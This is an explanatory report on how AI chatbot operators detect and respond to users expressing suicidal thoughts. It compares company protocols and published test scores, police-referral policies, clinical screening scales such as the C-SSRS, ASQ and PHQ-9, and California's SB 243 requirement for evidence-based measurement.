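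The steps so far can happen without anyone reading the message. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, launched on 7 May 2026, adds human reviewers and a contact chosen by the user. An adult user can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers reads the case, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, without any of the conversation.

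A similar system alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. Neither system covers the person in the example unless they are a teenager with a linked account or have already named a contact. Even then, a single passive remark might not count as serious enough to trigger an alert.

This stage could produce some of the best evidence about a protocol. An operator could report how many flags went to reviewers, how long the reviewers took, how often they agreed with the classifier, and how many contacts they notified. OpenAI's announcement gives none of these figures.

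Emergency services are the last possible contact. OpenAI said in 2025 that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of concern for users' privacy (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). ConsumerAffairs reported weeks later that ChatGPT might alert the authorities about suicidal minors. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that sent self-harm cases to law enforcement or connected users directly to a human helper. Clinicians can be legally required to act in a similar situation, but they usually know who and where the patient is.

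### What eight operators publish

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* identifies six common types of response to users in crisis. The table compares how seven large or well-known operators and one small one describe their own responses. The entries for Google and xAI, and part of Meta's, rely on Saltz and Leibowicz's survey of company policies as of February 2026. Character.AI's come from its announcements of December 2024, including one quoted in Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). A dash marks a point that these sources don't cover.

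| Operator | Signals detected | Action taken | Who reviews | Who is told | Test results | Date and version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Signs of mental or emotional distress, typed or on web pages in Atlas; a "serious safety concern" for alerts | Supportive reply, refusal of harmful requests, helpline notice | Trained staff, before any notice to a trusted contact | Trusted contact, if the user has named one; parents with linked accounts | One figure, October 2025 | Spread over several pages; Trusted Contact dated 7 May 2026 |
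| Anthropic (Claude) | Thoughts of suicide or self-harm, worry about someone else, fiction on these themes | Supportive reply, helpline banner | Nobody named for automated flags | Nobody named | None in the protocol; scores in a post of December 2025 | No date or version |
| Character.AI | Language about suicide or self-harm, "in certain cases" | Pop-up with a hotline; filters on messages and replies | – | – | – | December 2024 |
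| Replika | Messages that a classifier labels "self-harm" | Prepared reply, hotline numbers | Nobody named | Nobody named | No figures | No date or version |
| Meta (Meta AI, Llama) | Self-harm topics in teenagers' chats; a self-harm category in its filter for developers | Teenagers' chatbots decline the topic and point to experts; developers choose their own response | Reviewers specified for alerts | Has an alert route separate from the police | – | Teen policy announced by September 2025 |
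| Google (Gemini) | Prompts with a high probability of self-harm or suicide | Crisis resources in place of a continued conversation | Staff may read chats; no crisis role stated | – | – | Live policy, February 2026 |
| xAI (Grok) | Self-harm, classed as "Critical Harm" | Crisis resources, reportedly not every time | Staff may read chats; no crisis role stated | – | – | Policy of January 2025 |
| Daydream | Self-harm or suicidal thinking in every one-to-one message; rising risk in a session | No reply, full-screen panel of resources | Nobody named | Nobody named | None | 9 June 2026, no version |

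Anthropic's protocol is the fullest document from a large company here, and it states its scope unusually clearly. Anthropic limits automated detection to its "consumer facing application", so a start-up that builds a companion on Claude can't assume its product will include the banner. The protocol also covers users who are worried about someone else. Anthropic repeatedly calls its methods "evidence-based" but names no clinical scale or study and gives no threshold or error rate. It mentions assessing how specific and imminent a suicide risk is only for cases that reach it by routes other than automated detection, such as a report from another user.

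Anthropic already publishes detailed numbers on other safety work. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, 42,000 successful appeals, and 15,079 reports of child sexual exploitation, broken down by how the company detected the material. Under suicide and self-harm, it only links to the protocol. California doesn't require a referral count until 2027, so the omission breaks no rule, but the detail in the other figures suggests that the obstacle isn't technical.

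Replika describes its product in a blog post and on a short help page, and the two descriptions hardly overlap. The blog post covers classifiers, prepared replies and a "Get Help" button with nine categories, including one for a crisis. On the help page, Replika simply tells anyone in immediate danger to leave the app and call emergency services. A reader can't tell whether the company still uses the older measures described in the blog post.

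Meta's approach differs by product. The company said in September 2025 that its own chatbots would no longer discuss self-harm or suicide with teenagers and would direct them to expert resources instead, according to DRG News (2025). Meta also gives away its Llama models along with Llama Guard, a filter that recognises self-harm content. Developers who build on Llama can choose whether to use the filter.

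Nearly all operators handle dates and versions poorly. OpenAI's help page on helplines carried only a relative date, "Updated: 20 days ago", so later readers can't tell which text applied on a given day. MatchWell's protocol has an effective date and a version number, but consists of a few short lists. Inflection AI dates its protocol and cites the California statute by section, but promises "custom safety benchmarks" without giving a result.

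Small operators' claims are generally easier to check than those of large companies, which have far more to lose and have mostly chosen wording that is harder to contradict. Daydream, for example, says it examines every one-to-one message before generating a reply, and a tester could check this in an afternoon. The company adds that these are its current practices, "not guarantees of any particular outcome".

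### The companies' own test scores

Anthropic's December 2025 post has the most detailed results from a large company. On single messages that involved clear risk, three models responded appropriately 98.6% to 99.3% of the time. They refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5's 14% failure rate in these conversations was ten times its rate on single messages.

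In a harder test, the company had newer models continue real conversations that users had shared as feedback, some of which older models had handled badly. Opus 4.5 recovered well in 91% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

Anthropic set the standard for "appropriate" itself. It also ran the tests without Claude.ai's system prompt, to isolate the model's own tendencies, so the scores don't describe the complete product. The scores also don't cover the classifier, and the company hasn't said in its protocol or in this post how often the banner appears when it should.

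In an automated test on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the replies from OpenAI's model met the company's standards. This appears to be the source of ABC7 Bay Area's October 2025 report that ChatGPT, by the company's own admission, fails to direct people to professional resources 9% of the time. If so, the 9% is a share of test replies, not of real users, and a failure could be any departure from OpenAI's standards, not only a missing referral.

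The most transparent test comes from October Health, a much smaller company that runs an assistant called Luna. On 18 September 2026 it tested Luna on 100 scripted messages, 20 in each of five groups, from passive ideation to a crisis with a plan. A model judge gave each reply up to eight points for detection, empathy, safety action and tone, and separately checked it for harmful advice. October Health's *Risk of Harm Detection* (2026) reports that Luna passed on 99 messages. The company also described the one failure, in which Luna treated a plan to record future messages for a niece as an ordinary project and didn't ask whether it might be a farewell.

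The 99% pass rate includes 29 automatic passes, given when a moderation filter intercepted the message and sent a standard emergency response. The judge assessed the other 71 replies and passed 70. The test used single messages and left out Luna's memory, the emergency screen and notifications. October Health discloses all of this, names the models it used and recommends a new test after any material change. An October Health (2026) test from February used a different underlying model and a different judge, so comparing the two results can't show whether Luna improved.

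### When a private conversation reaches the police

A user who confides suicidal thoughts may reasonably want to know whether the police could come to their door. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines company policies on proactive referral, in which a company reports a private conversation to the authorities without a request. In October 2026 the researchers collected documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI and analysed 27 of them.

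The cases behind the study involve threats to other people. In September 2026, Anthropic contacted the authorities about a woman who had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office, and police in Florida arrested her. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February.

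Cheon and colleagues drew up eight criteria for a justified referral, based mainly on US rules that let therapists, health services and email providers break confidentiality. Some are strict requirements, such as serious danger to life or physical safety, a human decision based on facts in the conversation, and advance notice of the procedure. Imminent danger and an identifiable target are normally necessary, with narrow exceptions. They also recommend that companies report to the police only cases involving risks to others, and direct self-harm cases to crisis or emergency services. They argue that suicide isn't a crime in most places and that people who fear coercion hide their suicidal thoughts.

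Three of the researchers then judged each company on eight points they could determine from the policies, for a total of 48 judgments. They were unanimous on 41 and decided the rest by majority.

OpenAI came closest to meeting the criteria. It alone limited referral to imminent danger to others and stated that trained staff make the decision. It was also the only company to exclude self-harm cases from police referral, in an August 2025 notice describing what it was "currently" doing. The other five companies' documents don't rule out sending a suicidal user's conversation to the police. No company promised to tell users after a referral or disclosed which specific facts would trigger one.

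OpenAI's good result depends on which of its documents takes precedence. Its privacy policy, which is newer than its notice on referrals, still allows it to share information with governments for the safety of users, which, read broadly, could include someone at risk of suicide. The researchers let the more specific notice override the policy, but acknowledge that this was their own choice. If the policy prevails, no company has narrowed its discretion.

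The study covers only what companies have written, and its three authors, applying their own criteria, may agree with one another more readily than outsiders would. Together with Saltz and Leibowicz's finding that no company was known to refer self-harm cases, the study suggests that most companies have reserved more power than they use. A worried user can't rely on companies continuing to leave that power unused, because they can change their practice without changing the text.

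### From a general promise to a checkable one

Many of these texts can be summarized as "We direct users in crisis to help." An operator could keep that promise by showing a hotline number once a year. To make the promise checkable, the operator has to add details, each of which is a further commitment.

The first detail is which signs count. If the operator names "a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, or an intention to attempt it", it has accepted responsibility for passive ideation, including the message about not waking up, and can no longer defend a miss by arguing that the user wasn't in crisis. The operator should also state whether it covers users worried about someone else, as Anthropic does.

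The next part of a published protocol is the action and its timing. A tester can check a statement such as "We show a notice with a 988 link no later than the chatbot's next reply" because it specifies what should appear and when. An operator that promises this for every such message would break the promise if it hid the notice for two hours after each appearance, as Claude does. It could instead promise one notice per two-hour period, which would be less protective but honest.

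The promise should also state where it applies. An operator that mentions only typed messages in its own app has made no commitment about voice calls, uploaded images or other companies' products built on its model. One that writes "in all modes" must test all of them. Adding Spanish requires Spanish test conversations that fluent speakers have written or checked, not just a translated hotline notice. Safeguards can weaken over a long chat, so an operator that writes "at any point in the first 200 messages" must test at message 190 as well as message 2.

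A rate is the hardest detail to state properly. Nobody can check a claim such as "We reach 95% of users at risk", because the users the system misses aren't counted. The operator can only promise a rate on test conversations that people have already labelled. It should give the rate for each sign separately, since an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 80% of the test conversations contain explicit statements and 20% contain passive ones. If the system catches 99% of the explicit statements and 79% of the passive ones, its overall rate is 95%, even though it misses about one passive statement in five.

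The number of test conversations also matters. If a system catches 95 out of 100, its true rate on similar conversations could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If it catches 950 out of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 93% to 96%. But dividing 1,000 conversations among three signs and two languages leaves only about 167 in each group, and the range for a single group widens to about 91% to 97%. The operator also has to report false alarms, because otherwise it could score 100% by showing the notice to everyone.

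With all these details, and invented figures, the promise might read:

> When an adult types in English or Spanish that they wish to be dead, are thinking of suicide or intend to attempt it, our app shows a notice with a 988 link no later than the chatbot's next reply. This applies to the first 200 messages of a conversation. In our November 2026 test of 1,000 labelled conversations, using model 4.2 and classifier 7, the notice appeared on time in at least 95% of cases for each sign and language. It appeared in 3% of 1,000 comparison conversations without these signs. We repeat the test before changing the model or classifier, and publish every result.

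The last sentence may be the hardest to keep, because operators change their models often and would have to delay a release whenever the test wasn't ready. They also couldn't publish only the good results. If the operator adds that a trained person reviews serious cases within an hour, it needs enough staff at all hours, including public holidays. OpenAI says it will "strive" to do so, which commits it to trying but doesn't guarantee a review within the hour.

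Users, testers and eventually claimants have many more ways to prove an operator wrong if it publishes such a text than if it only says it takes safety seriously. That is presumably why so few operators have published one, and California's law doesn't push them to.

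## How do clinicians measure suicidal ideation?

Clinicians measure suicidal ideation by asking patients fixed questions and scoring the answers by a fixed rule. They rely on research that has compared those scores with a longer interview or with what patients later did. Readers will presumably think of this kind of evidence when a chatbot operator calls its methods "evidence-based".

Clinicians measure suicidal ideation to detect whether a patient has suicidal thoughts now, to grade how severe those thoughts are, or to predict whether the patient will later attempt suicide. A questionnaire can be good at detection and nearly useless for prediction, but people who call one "validated" often don't say for which task.

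### The Columbia scale

The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS, is mainly a tool for grading. Researchers at three American universities developed it because clinicians and scientists were using different words for the same behaviour, which made their results hard to compare. An interviewer, usually a clinician, places the patient's thoughts in one of five grades:

1. a wish to be dead
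2. active thoughts of suicide, without a method
3. active thoughts that include a method
4. some intent to act
5. intent with a plan

Grade 1 is passive ideation and the higher grades are active. The interviewer also rates five aspects of the intensity of the worst thoughts: how often they come, how long they last, whether the patient can control them, what holds the patient back, and the reasons for them. Separate items cover behaviour, including actual attempts, attempts that were interrupted or that the patient broke off, preparations, and self-injury without intent to die.

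Many services use a shorter screening version. *Assessment of acute and non-acute suicide crisis symptoms*, a Korean validation of a different scale, describes how the screening version is scored. The patient answers yes or no to five questions on ideation and one on behaviour, and the ideation score is the highest grade among the ideation questions answered yes. A score of 4 or 5 puts the patient in the high-risk group.

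The developers tested the full scale on 124 adolescents who had recently attempted suicide, 312 adolescents with depression, and 237 adults in psychiatric emergency care. They reported sensitivity and specificity of 93% or more, but only for past *behaviour*. Among the adolescents who had attempted suicide, the scale identified every actual and interrupted attempt recorded on an older Columbia form. Only 15 of these adolescents had any such event during the study, and the same interviewers filled in both forms.

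For ideation, the developers instead reported how the scale's grades correlated with other measures. The correlations ranged from 0.36 with a self-report questionnaire, among the depressed adolescents, to 0.80 with a single question about suicidal thoughts, among those who had attempted suicide. The grades therefore agree with other measures of ideation, sometimes loosely, but these studies don't show what share of people with ideation the scale detects.

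*Initial Validity and Reliability Data on the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, a 2011 commentary on this work, called it an important first step but warned that results from other groups of patients would be only as good as the scale's validation in those groups. *Psychometric Reevaluation of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2016) noted the scale's emerging "gold-standard" status, but also that little research had examined whether it predicts anything.

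### Four questions for the emergency department

The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) are designed to detect suicide risk. Staff without psychiatric training can ask them in under two minutes, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health's *ASQ Information Sheet*. According to *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, a systematic review, the first two questions ask whether, in the past few weeks, the patient has wished to be dead or felt that they or their family would be better off if they were dead. The others ask about thoughts of killing themselves in the past week and about any past suicide attempt. Answering yes to any question, or refusing to answer, makes the screen positive, and staff then ask whether the patient is having thoughts of killing themselves right now.

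The ASQ includes a question about past attempts, so someone who attempted suicide ten years ago and hasn't thought about it since will screen positive every time. That may be sensible in a hospital, since a past attempt is a strong warning sign, but a positive result doesn't necessarily mean the person is having suicidal thoughts now.

*Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)* (Horowitz, Bridge and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which research assistants put 17 candidate questions to 524 patients aged 10 to 21 in three urban emergency departments. The patients then completed the Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire, a longer form that asks how often they have particular thoughts. The researchers looked for the smallest set of questions that would identify nearly everyone the longer form classed as at elevated risk. The four they kept had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.6%.

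### What a positive result means

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the probability that a flagged patient is a true case. It can't be calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone because it also depends heavily on how common the problem is among the people tested.

In the ASQ study, 344 of the patients had come in with a medical complaint, such as an ankle injury or a headache. The longer form classed 14 of them as at elevated risk. The ASQ flagged 13 of the 14 (a sensitivity of 93%) and left 310 of the other 330 unflagged (a specificity of 94%). Of the 33 patients it flagged, 13 were true cases, a positive predictive value of 39%.

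The other 180 patients had come in for psychiatric reasons. The ASQ's specificity was much worse in this group, at 66%, but its positive predictive value was 71%. Nearly half of these patients were at elevated risk to begin with, so a flag was more likely to be right.

By the same arithmetic, most flags are wrong where cases are rare. Suppose staff asked the four questions of 100,000 people, of whom 100 were at elevated risk, and the ASQ performed as well as it did across the whole study. It would flag 97 of the 100, along with about 12,400 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

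The 96.9% sensitivity calls for some caution. The researchers deliberately recruited a high proportion of psychiatric patients, who made up 84 of the 98 true cases, so the figure for medical patients is based on 14 people and could plausibly be as low as 66%. They also tested the four questions on the same patients they had used to choose them, which tends to overstate accuracy. Sensitivity was also significantly lower among black patients than among others.

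Later studies have mostly been reassuring. Horowitz, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions for Adult Medical Inpatients*, tested the questions on 727 adults in four hospitals and reported 100% sensitivity and 89% specificity. With only 35 true cases, however, the real sensitivity could be 90%. *Urdu-Language Translation and Validation of the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) Tool* compared the questions with a clinician's own assessment, a tougher standard, in 300 patients. Sensitivity was 94%, but specificity was lower, at 74%, and about half of the positive screens were false alarms.

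Hospitals now use the ASQ on a large scale. One medical centre in the south-eastern United States screened every patient aged 12 and over and recorded 76,924 screenings in a year, according to *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting*. The ASQ has also been used with American Indian and Alaska Native patients, although nobody had validated its questions in that population, according to *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*. Staff in that study had documented a completed screen for only 63% of patients, so screening alone could have missed people at risk.

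### Item 9 of a depression questionnaire

Far more people are probably asked about suicidal thoughts through the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire that patients can complete themselves. Item 9 asks how often in the last two weeks they have been bothered by thoughts "that you would be better off dead, or of hurting yourself". Answers range from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and clinicians usually treat any score above 0 as a positive screen.

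Item 9 of the PHQ-9 combines passive ideation with self-harm, so a clinician who sees a score of 2 can't tell which the patient meant. It also doesn't cover intent or planning. *Nonresponse to an item assessing firearm ownership* notes that the questionnaire's well-known validation figures, 88% for both sensitivity and specificity, are for detecting major depression from the total score. They don't measure how accurately item 9 detects suicidal ideation.

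In *The PHQ-9 Item 9*, Na, Yaramala and colleagues compared the item with an electronic version of the C-SSRS in 841 patients from a US network of depression centres. They counted as true cases only patients who reported intent to act or recent suicidal behaviour, who made up 13.4% of the total, while 41.1% gave a positive answer to item 9. The item's sensitivity was 87.6%, its specificity 66.1% and its positive predictive value 28.6%. Some of the false positives were presumably people who wished to be dead but had no intent to act, whom the item is supposed to find. But the item also performed poorly against the C-SSRS's ideation questions, and the researchers judged it insufficient for either purpose.

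Item 9 also seems to miss many people. *Limitations of screening for depression as a proxy for suicide risk* reports that 73 of 116 hospital patients who screened positive for suicide risk had not endorsed item 9. This may overstate how often the item misses current suicidal thoughts. The 116 came from the same 727 adults as the ASQ's adult validation, in which the longer questionnaire found only 35 people at elevated risk. So around 80 of the 116 were positive on the ASQ alone, and many of them may have attempted suicide in the past but had no current thoughts to report.

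A study of young people with diabetes, *Suicide Risk Screening in a Diverse Cohort of Youth*, supports this reading. Item 9 identified 19 of the 34 patients who screened positive on the ASQ. When the researchers left out the ASQ's question about past attempts, item 9's sensitivity among patients with type 1 diabetes rose from 60% to 92%.

The US Veterans Health Administration uses the item only as a first step. Veterans who answer it positively then go through the C-SSRS, according to *Implementation of collaborative care for depression in VA HIV clinics*. This seems the best use of a quick question that produces many false alarms, but it misses people at risk who answer "not at all".

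### Beck's scale

The oldest of the four instruments is the Scale for Suicide Ideation, which the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and his colleagues Kovacs and Weissman published in 1979. A clinician scores 19 items on the patient's thoughts, plans and intentions from 0 to 2 each, so the maximum total is 38. In their original paper, *Assessment of Suicidal Intention*, they found that the items fell into three clusters: active desire for suicide, specific plans, and passive desire. Two patients with the same total can therefore be in quite different states, one with a strong wish to be dead and the other with a plan.

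In the self-report version, the first five items screen patients to decide who needs to complete the rest. *Positive imagery in depressive suicidal patients*, a trial that used the scale to measure outcomes, notes that it has no established cut-off. Without one, scores don't divide patients into flagged and unflagged groups, so the scale has no single sensitivity or specificity for detecting ideation. It is more useful for following one person over time. *Intensity of Suicidal Ideation (Continuum)*, an entry in the PhenX Toolkit catalogue of research measures, recommends the interview version for people aged 17 and over, partly because it picks up change.

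In *Scale for Suicide Ideation*, Beck, Steer and Ranieri tested the self-report version of the scale on 50 psychiatric inpatients and 55 outpatients. They found it valid and reliable for rapid assessment, but warned that it shouldn't replace the clinical interview. In *German Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation (BSS)*, Kliem, Lohmann and colleagues (2017) later gave it to a representative sample of 2,450 people in Germany.

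### How quickly ideation changes

Each of these scales gives a clinician one answer for a period of days, weeks or a lifetime. To see how suicidal thoughts change during that period, researchers send a few short questions to people's phones several times a day, a method called ecological momentary assessment.

Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, used repeated short surveys to track suicidal thoughts in 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and 36 inpatients with suicidal thoughts. More than a quarter of the ratings differed by at least one standard deviation from the same person's previous rating a few hours earlier, and nearly every participant had at least one change that large. Participants were at unusually high risk, and surveys this short leave out most of what an interviewer would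 ask. Still, someone can truthfully deny having suicidal thoughts at a morning appointment and have them by the evening.

The underlying vulnerability changes much more slowly. Among about 510,000 outpatients in four US health systems, those who reported any thoughts of death or self-harm on item 9 still had at least twice the usual risk of a suicide attempt 18 months later.

### Predicting an attempt

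Patients in those health systems who answered "nearly every day" to item 9 had about a 3.5% chance of a recorded suicide attempt over the next two years, compared with 0.5% for those who answered "not at all". This sevenfold difference is clinically important. But about 96% of patients in the highest group had no recorded attempt in that time, so a scale can separate groups well and still be little help in predicting which individual will attempt suicide.

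*Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* (Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies that had followed patients to see who later attempted or died by suicide. The reviewers excluded 14 of the 35 studies as too prone to bias, which left 15 instruments. None of these met the review's standard of sensitivity above 80% and specificity above 50%, which the reviewers called lenient. The SAD PERSONS scale, a checklist used in emergency care, identified 15% of the people who went on to attempt suicide. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule identified 97%, but also flagged about 80% of the people who did not attempt suicide.

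The table shows evidence on how well the instruments detect present ideation or risk and how well they predict later events. Each pair of figures gives sensitivity, then specificity. In the later-events column, the ASQ's figures come from *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents*, and the rest come from Runeson and colleagues.

| Instrument | Compared with another measure at the time | Compared with what happened later |
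|---|---|---|
| C-SSRS | No figures for ideation; 93% or more for past behaviour | Too few studies to judge |
| ASQ | 97% and 88% in young patients | 77% and 85%, then 67% and 84% in a later study, for a return to the emergency department over suicidal thoughts or behaviour |
| PHQ-9, item 9 | 88% and 66% | 80% and 70% for suicide; 78% and 70% for attempts |
| Beck's scale, current thoughts | No cut-off | 53% and 83% for suicide |
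| Beck's scale, worst point in life | No cut-off | 80% and 78% for suicide |

Two of these instruments narrowly missed the benchmark, which was admittedly arbitrary. Meeting it would have changed little, however, because suicide is so rare. The item 9 figures for suicide come from 84,418 patients, 46 of whom died by suicide. At a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%, item 9 would identify about 37 of those 46 and more than 25,000 other patients, or roughly one death for every 700 positive answers.

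Beck's scale was more predictive when clinicians asked about the worst point in the patient's life rather than current thoughts, so asking only about current thoughts may miss the more informative answer. The C-SSRS developers found something similar among adolescents who had already attempted suicide. Those who had ever had suicidal thoughts with some intent to act had about three times the odds of attempting again during the study, although the estimate is imprecise and the true ratio could be anywhere from just above 1 to about 10.

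*Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that individual risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance, with no improvement over the decades. Statistical models that combine many factors are more accurate overall, but because suicide is rare, they still flag many people who do not die by it. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 such models. For most of them, at most 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

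The 2022 guideline *Self-harm*, from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises staff not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should get treatment. Staff can still ask about suicidal thoughts, but they shouldn't use the answers for either purpose. Instead, they should assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

### People who say no

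In the four health systems, 39% of the suicide attempts and 36% of the suicide deaths within 30 days of a questionnaire followed an answer of "not at all" to item 9. This is partly because about 83% of all the questionnaires had that answer, and even a small risk produces many cases in such a large group. The risk for any one patient who answered "not at all" was still low, with about one attempt in the next month for every 2,300 such answers.

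Psychiatric News (2013) reported that researchers who had studied the item earlier, in a single health system, also cautioned that answering no "does not rule out subsequent suicide attempt". They added that clinicians had seen the answers at the time. Some patients who said yes may therefore have received help that prevented an attempt, and clinicians had less reason to offer help to those who said no.

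*Patient Health Questionnaire Depression Scale as a Suicide Screening Instrument* (Uebelacker, German and colleagues, 2011) cites data that only 22% of people who died by suicide had spoken of it, even though contact with health professionals tends to increase beforehand. Some of the others may never have been asked, so their silence was not necessarily denial.

A patient who hides suicidal thoughts during screening looks the same in the records as one who develops them afterwards. Ideation can change quickly, so some of the people who denied it were surely telling the truth, but others had reasons to hide it. Before the ASQ study began, research assistants told young patients that they would inform their parents of any safety concerns. This was responsible, but it also gave frightened patients a reason to say no. People may also disclose thoughts in one place that they hide in another, as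 Sophie Rottenberg did when she confided in ChatGPT.

### Whether asking causes harm

Clinicians long worried that asking about suicide might plant the idea. *Does Asking About Suicide and Related Behaviours Induce Suicidal Ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies of adults and adolescents and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked. One of the best tests, *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould, Marrocco and colleagues, 2005), gave more than 2,000 high-school students a survey either with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, the students who had been asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal than the others.

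Some people find the questions unwelcome. Of the 274 eligible patients who declined to join the ASQ study, 22 said it was because of the nature of the questions. Patients in the study who gave a worrying answer went straight to a psychiatric assessment in the same building, so they were not left alone after answering yes.

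## What would count as an evidence-based method in a chatbot?

California requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't require them to report any measurements. The final text of *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) limits the annual report to referral counts and descriptions of protocols, so an operator that measured ideation among its users couldn't include the result.

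The marked-up versions in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) show that a late amendment added the sentence. The same amendment removed the independent audits and the requirement that operators count how often they detected suicidal ideation. The drafts with the count don't contain the sentence, so it doesn't appear to be a leftover from them. Perhaps legislators wanted to keep some standard for operators' methods after giving up the count and the audits, but the amendment contains no explanation.

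An even earlier draft would have required operators to report how many minors attempted suicide or died by suicide after the operator had detected their ideation. Researchers need this kind of follow-up to test whether a scale predicts suicidal behaviour. But operators would seldom have known about these outcomes, and legislators dropped the requirement early.

### Where the duty applies and when it began

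The sentence is in the law's reporting section, not its protocol section, and lawyers disagree about what it governs. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* applies it to the part of the annual report that describes how the operator restricts the chatbot's replies about suicide. Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd (2026), in *SB 243*, treat it as a separate duty to measure suicidal ideation. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as a rule about *detecting* ideation, but that wording comes from Oregon's law, not California's.

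California's text best supports reading this as a separate duty, because the sentence has its own subdivision and doesn't refer to the report. In practice, the duty would probably cover everyday detection too, since an operator has to find suicidal ideation in conversations before measuring it.

The start date is also arguable. The words "Beginning July 1, 2027" appear only in the subdivision on the annual report. The sentence requiring evidence-based methods has no date, so it presumably took effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2026. An operator could reply that the whole section concerns reporting, and that the Senate's floor analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), says the Assembly's amendments "delay the operative date". But the law's text delays only the reports. The first report will also count referrals from 2026, and it would be odd if operators could use any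 method they liked for that count.

Legislators had a chance to settle these points in 2026, when Adam's Law rewrote the neighbouring section, but they did not change the sentence. One provision of the new law comes close to a clinical definition. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from encouraging a child to engage in behaviours including self-harm, suicidal ideation and disordered eating, "as defined by widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines" (the text is on CalMatters). If that phrase applies to the whole list, as the comma before it suggests, suicidal ideation has its clinical meaning here, which includes passive ideation. A court might instead apply the phrase only to disordered eating.

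### What officials have said

Neither California's SB 243 nor Oregon's law assigns an agency to define "evidence-based". SB 243 doesn't mention the attorney general, and Oregon's law requires operators to post their reports online rather than send them to an agency.

The main official statement is *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025), from the California Department of Public Health, which houses the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. It says the department will review operators' data "for further policy recommendations" and expects to learn more about the scope of suicide-related issues on these platforms, but it doesn't say which methods qualify. Hanson describes operators as setting their own protocols and hoping for guidance on what regulators will accept. Lisson and colleagues advise companies to document the evidence behind how they assess users'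 statements. A court may well be the first to decide what "evidence-based method" requires, and it could choose among at least three readings.

### Asking the user

On the most clinical reading, the chatbot asks validated screening questions, such as the ASQ's, and scores the answers by the published rule. This is the most literal reading of "measuring". The questions are short, have known error rates and don't seem to plant the idea of suicide.

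In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this approach active assessment. They distinguish it from passive assessment, in which a model infers someone's state of mind from text they wrote for another purpose.

In the studies that tested these questions, hospital staff read out fixed wording and could arrange an assessment on the spot. A language model might reword a question, skip one, or accept a vague answer as a no. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, interviewed people about their personalities. Its scores correlated with standard measures at 0.443 at best, which means the two shared about a fifth of their variation. Fixed yes-or-no questions about suicide should be easier to score than an open interview. But evidence that a questionnaire works doesn't automatically apply to a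 chatbot's version of it, and Li and colleagues conclude that language models can't yet replace validated tools or clinical judgement in high-stakes assessment.

Screening also faces legal obstacles. Read literally, California's reporting clause calls for protocols that prohibit a chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation at all, and a screening question is such a response. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from attempting to diagnose a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device designed for that purpose. Asking one question isn't a diagnosis, but grading a child's suicidal thoughts from 1 to 5 comes closer to one.

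An operator also couldn't sensibly ask every user the ASQ's questions, because the screen would wrongly flag about one in eight. The operator therefore needs a way to choose whom to ask, usually a classifier.

### Validating a classifier

On the second reading, an operator complies if its classifier agrees closely enough with clinicians who have read the same text. This reading fits Oregon's law almost exactly, since the law requires evidence-based methods for "detecting input from the user". It also suits chatbots, because a classifier can examine millions of conversations without interrupting anyone, and testers can calculate its error rates.

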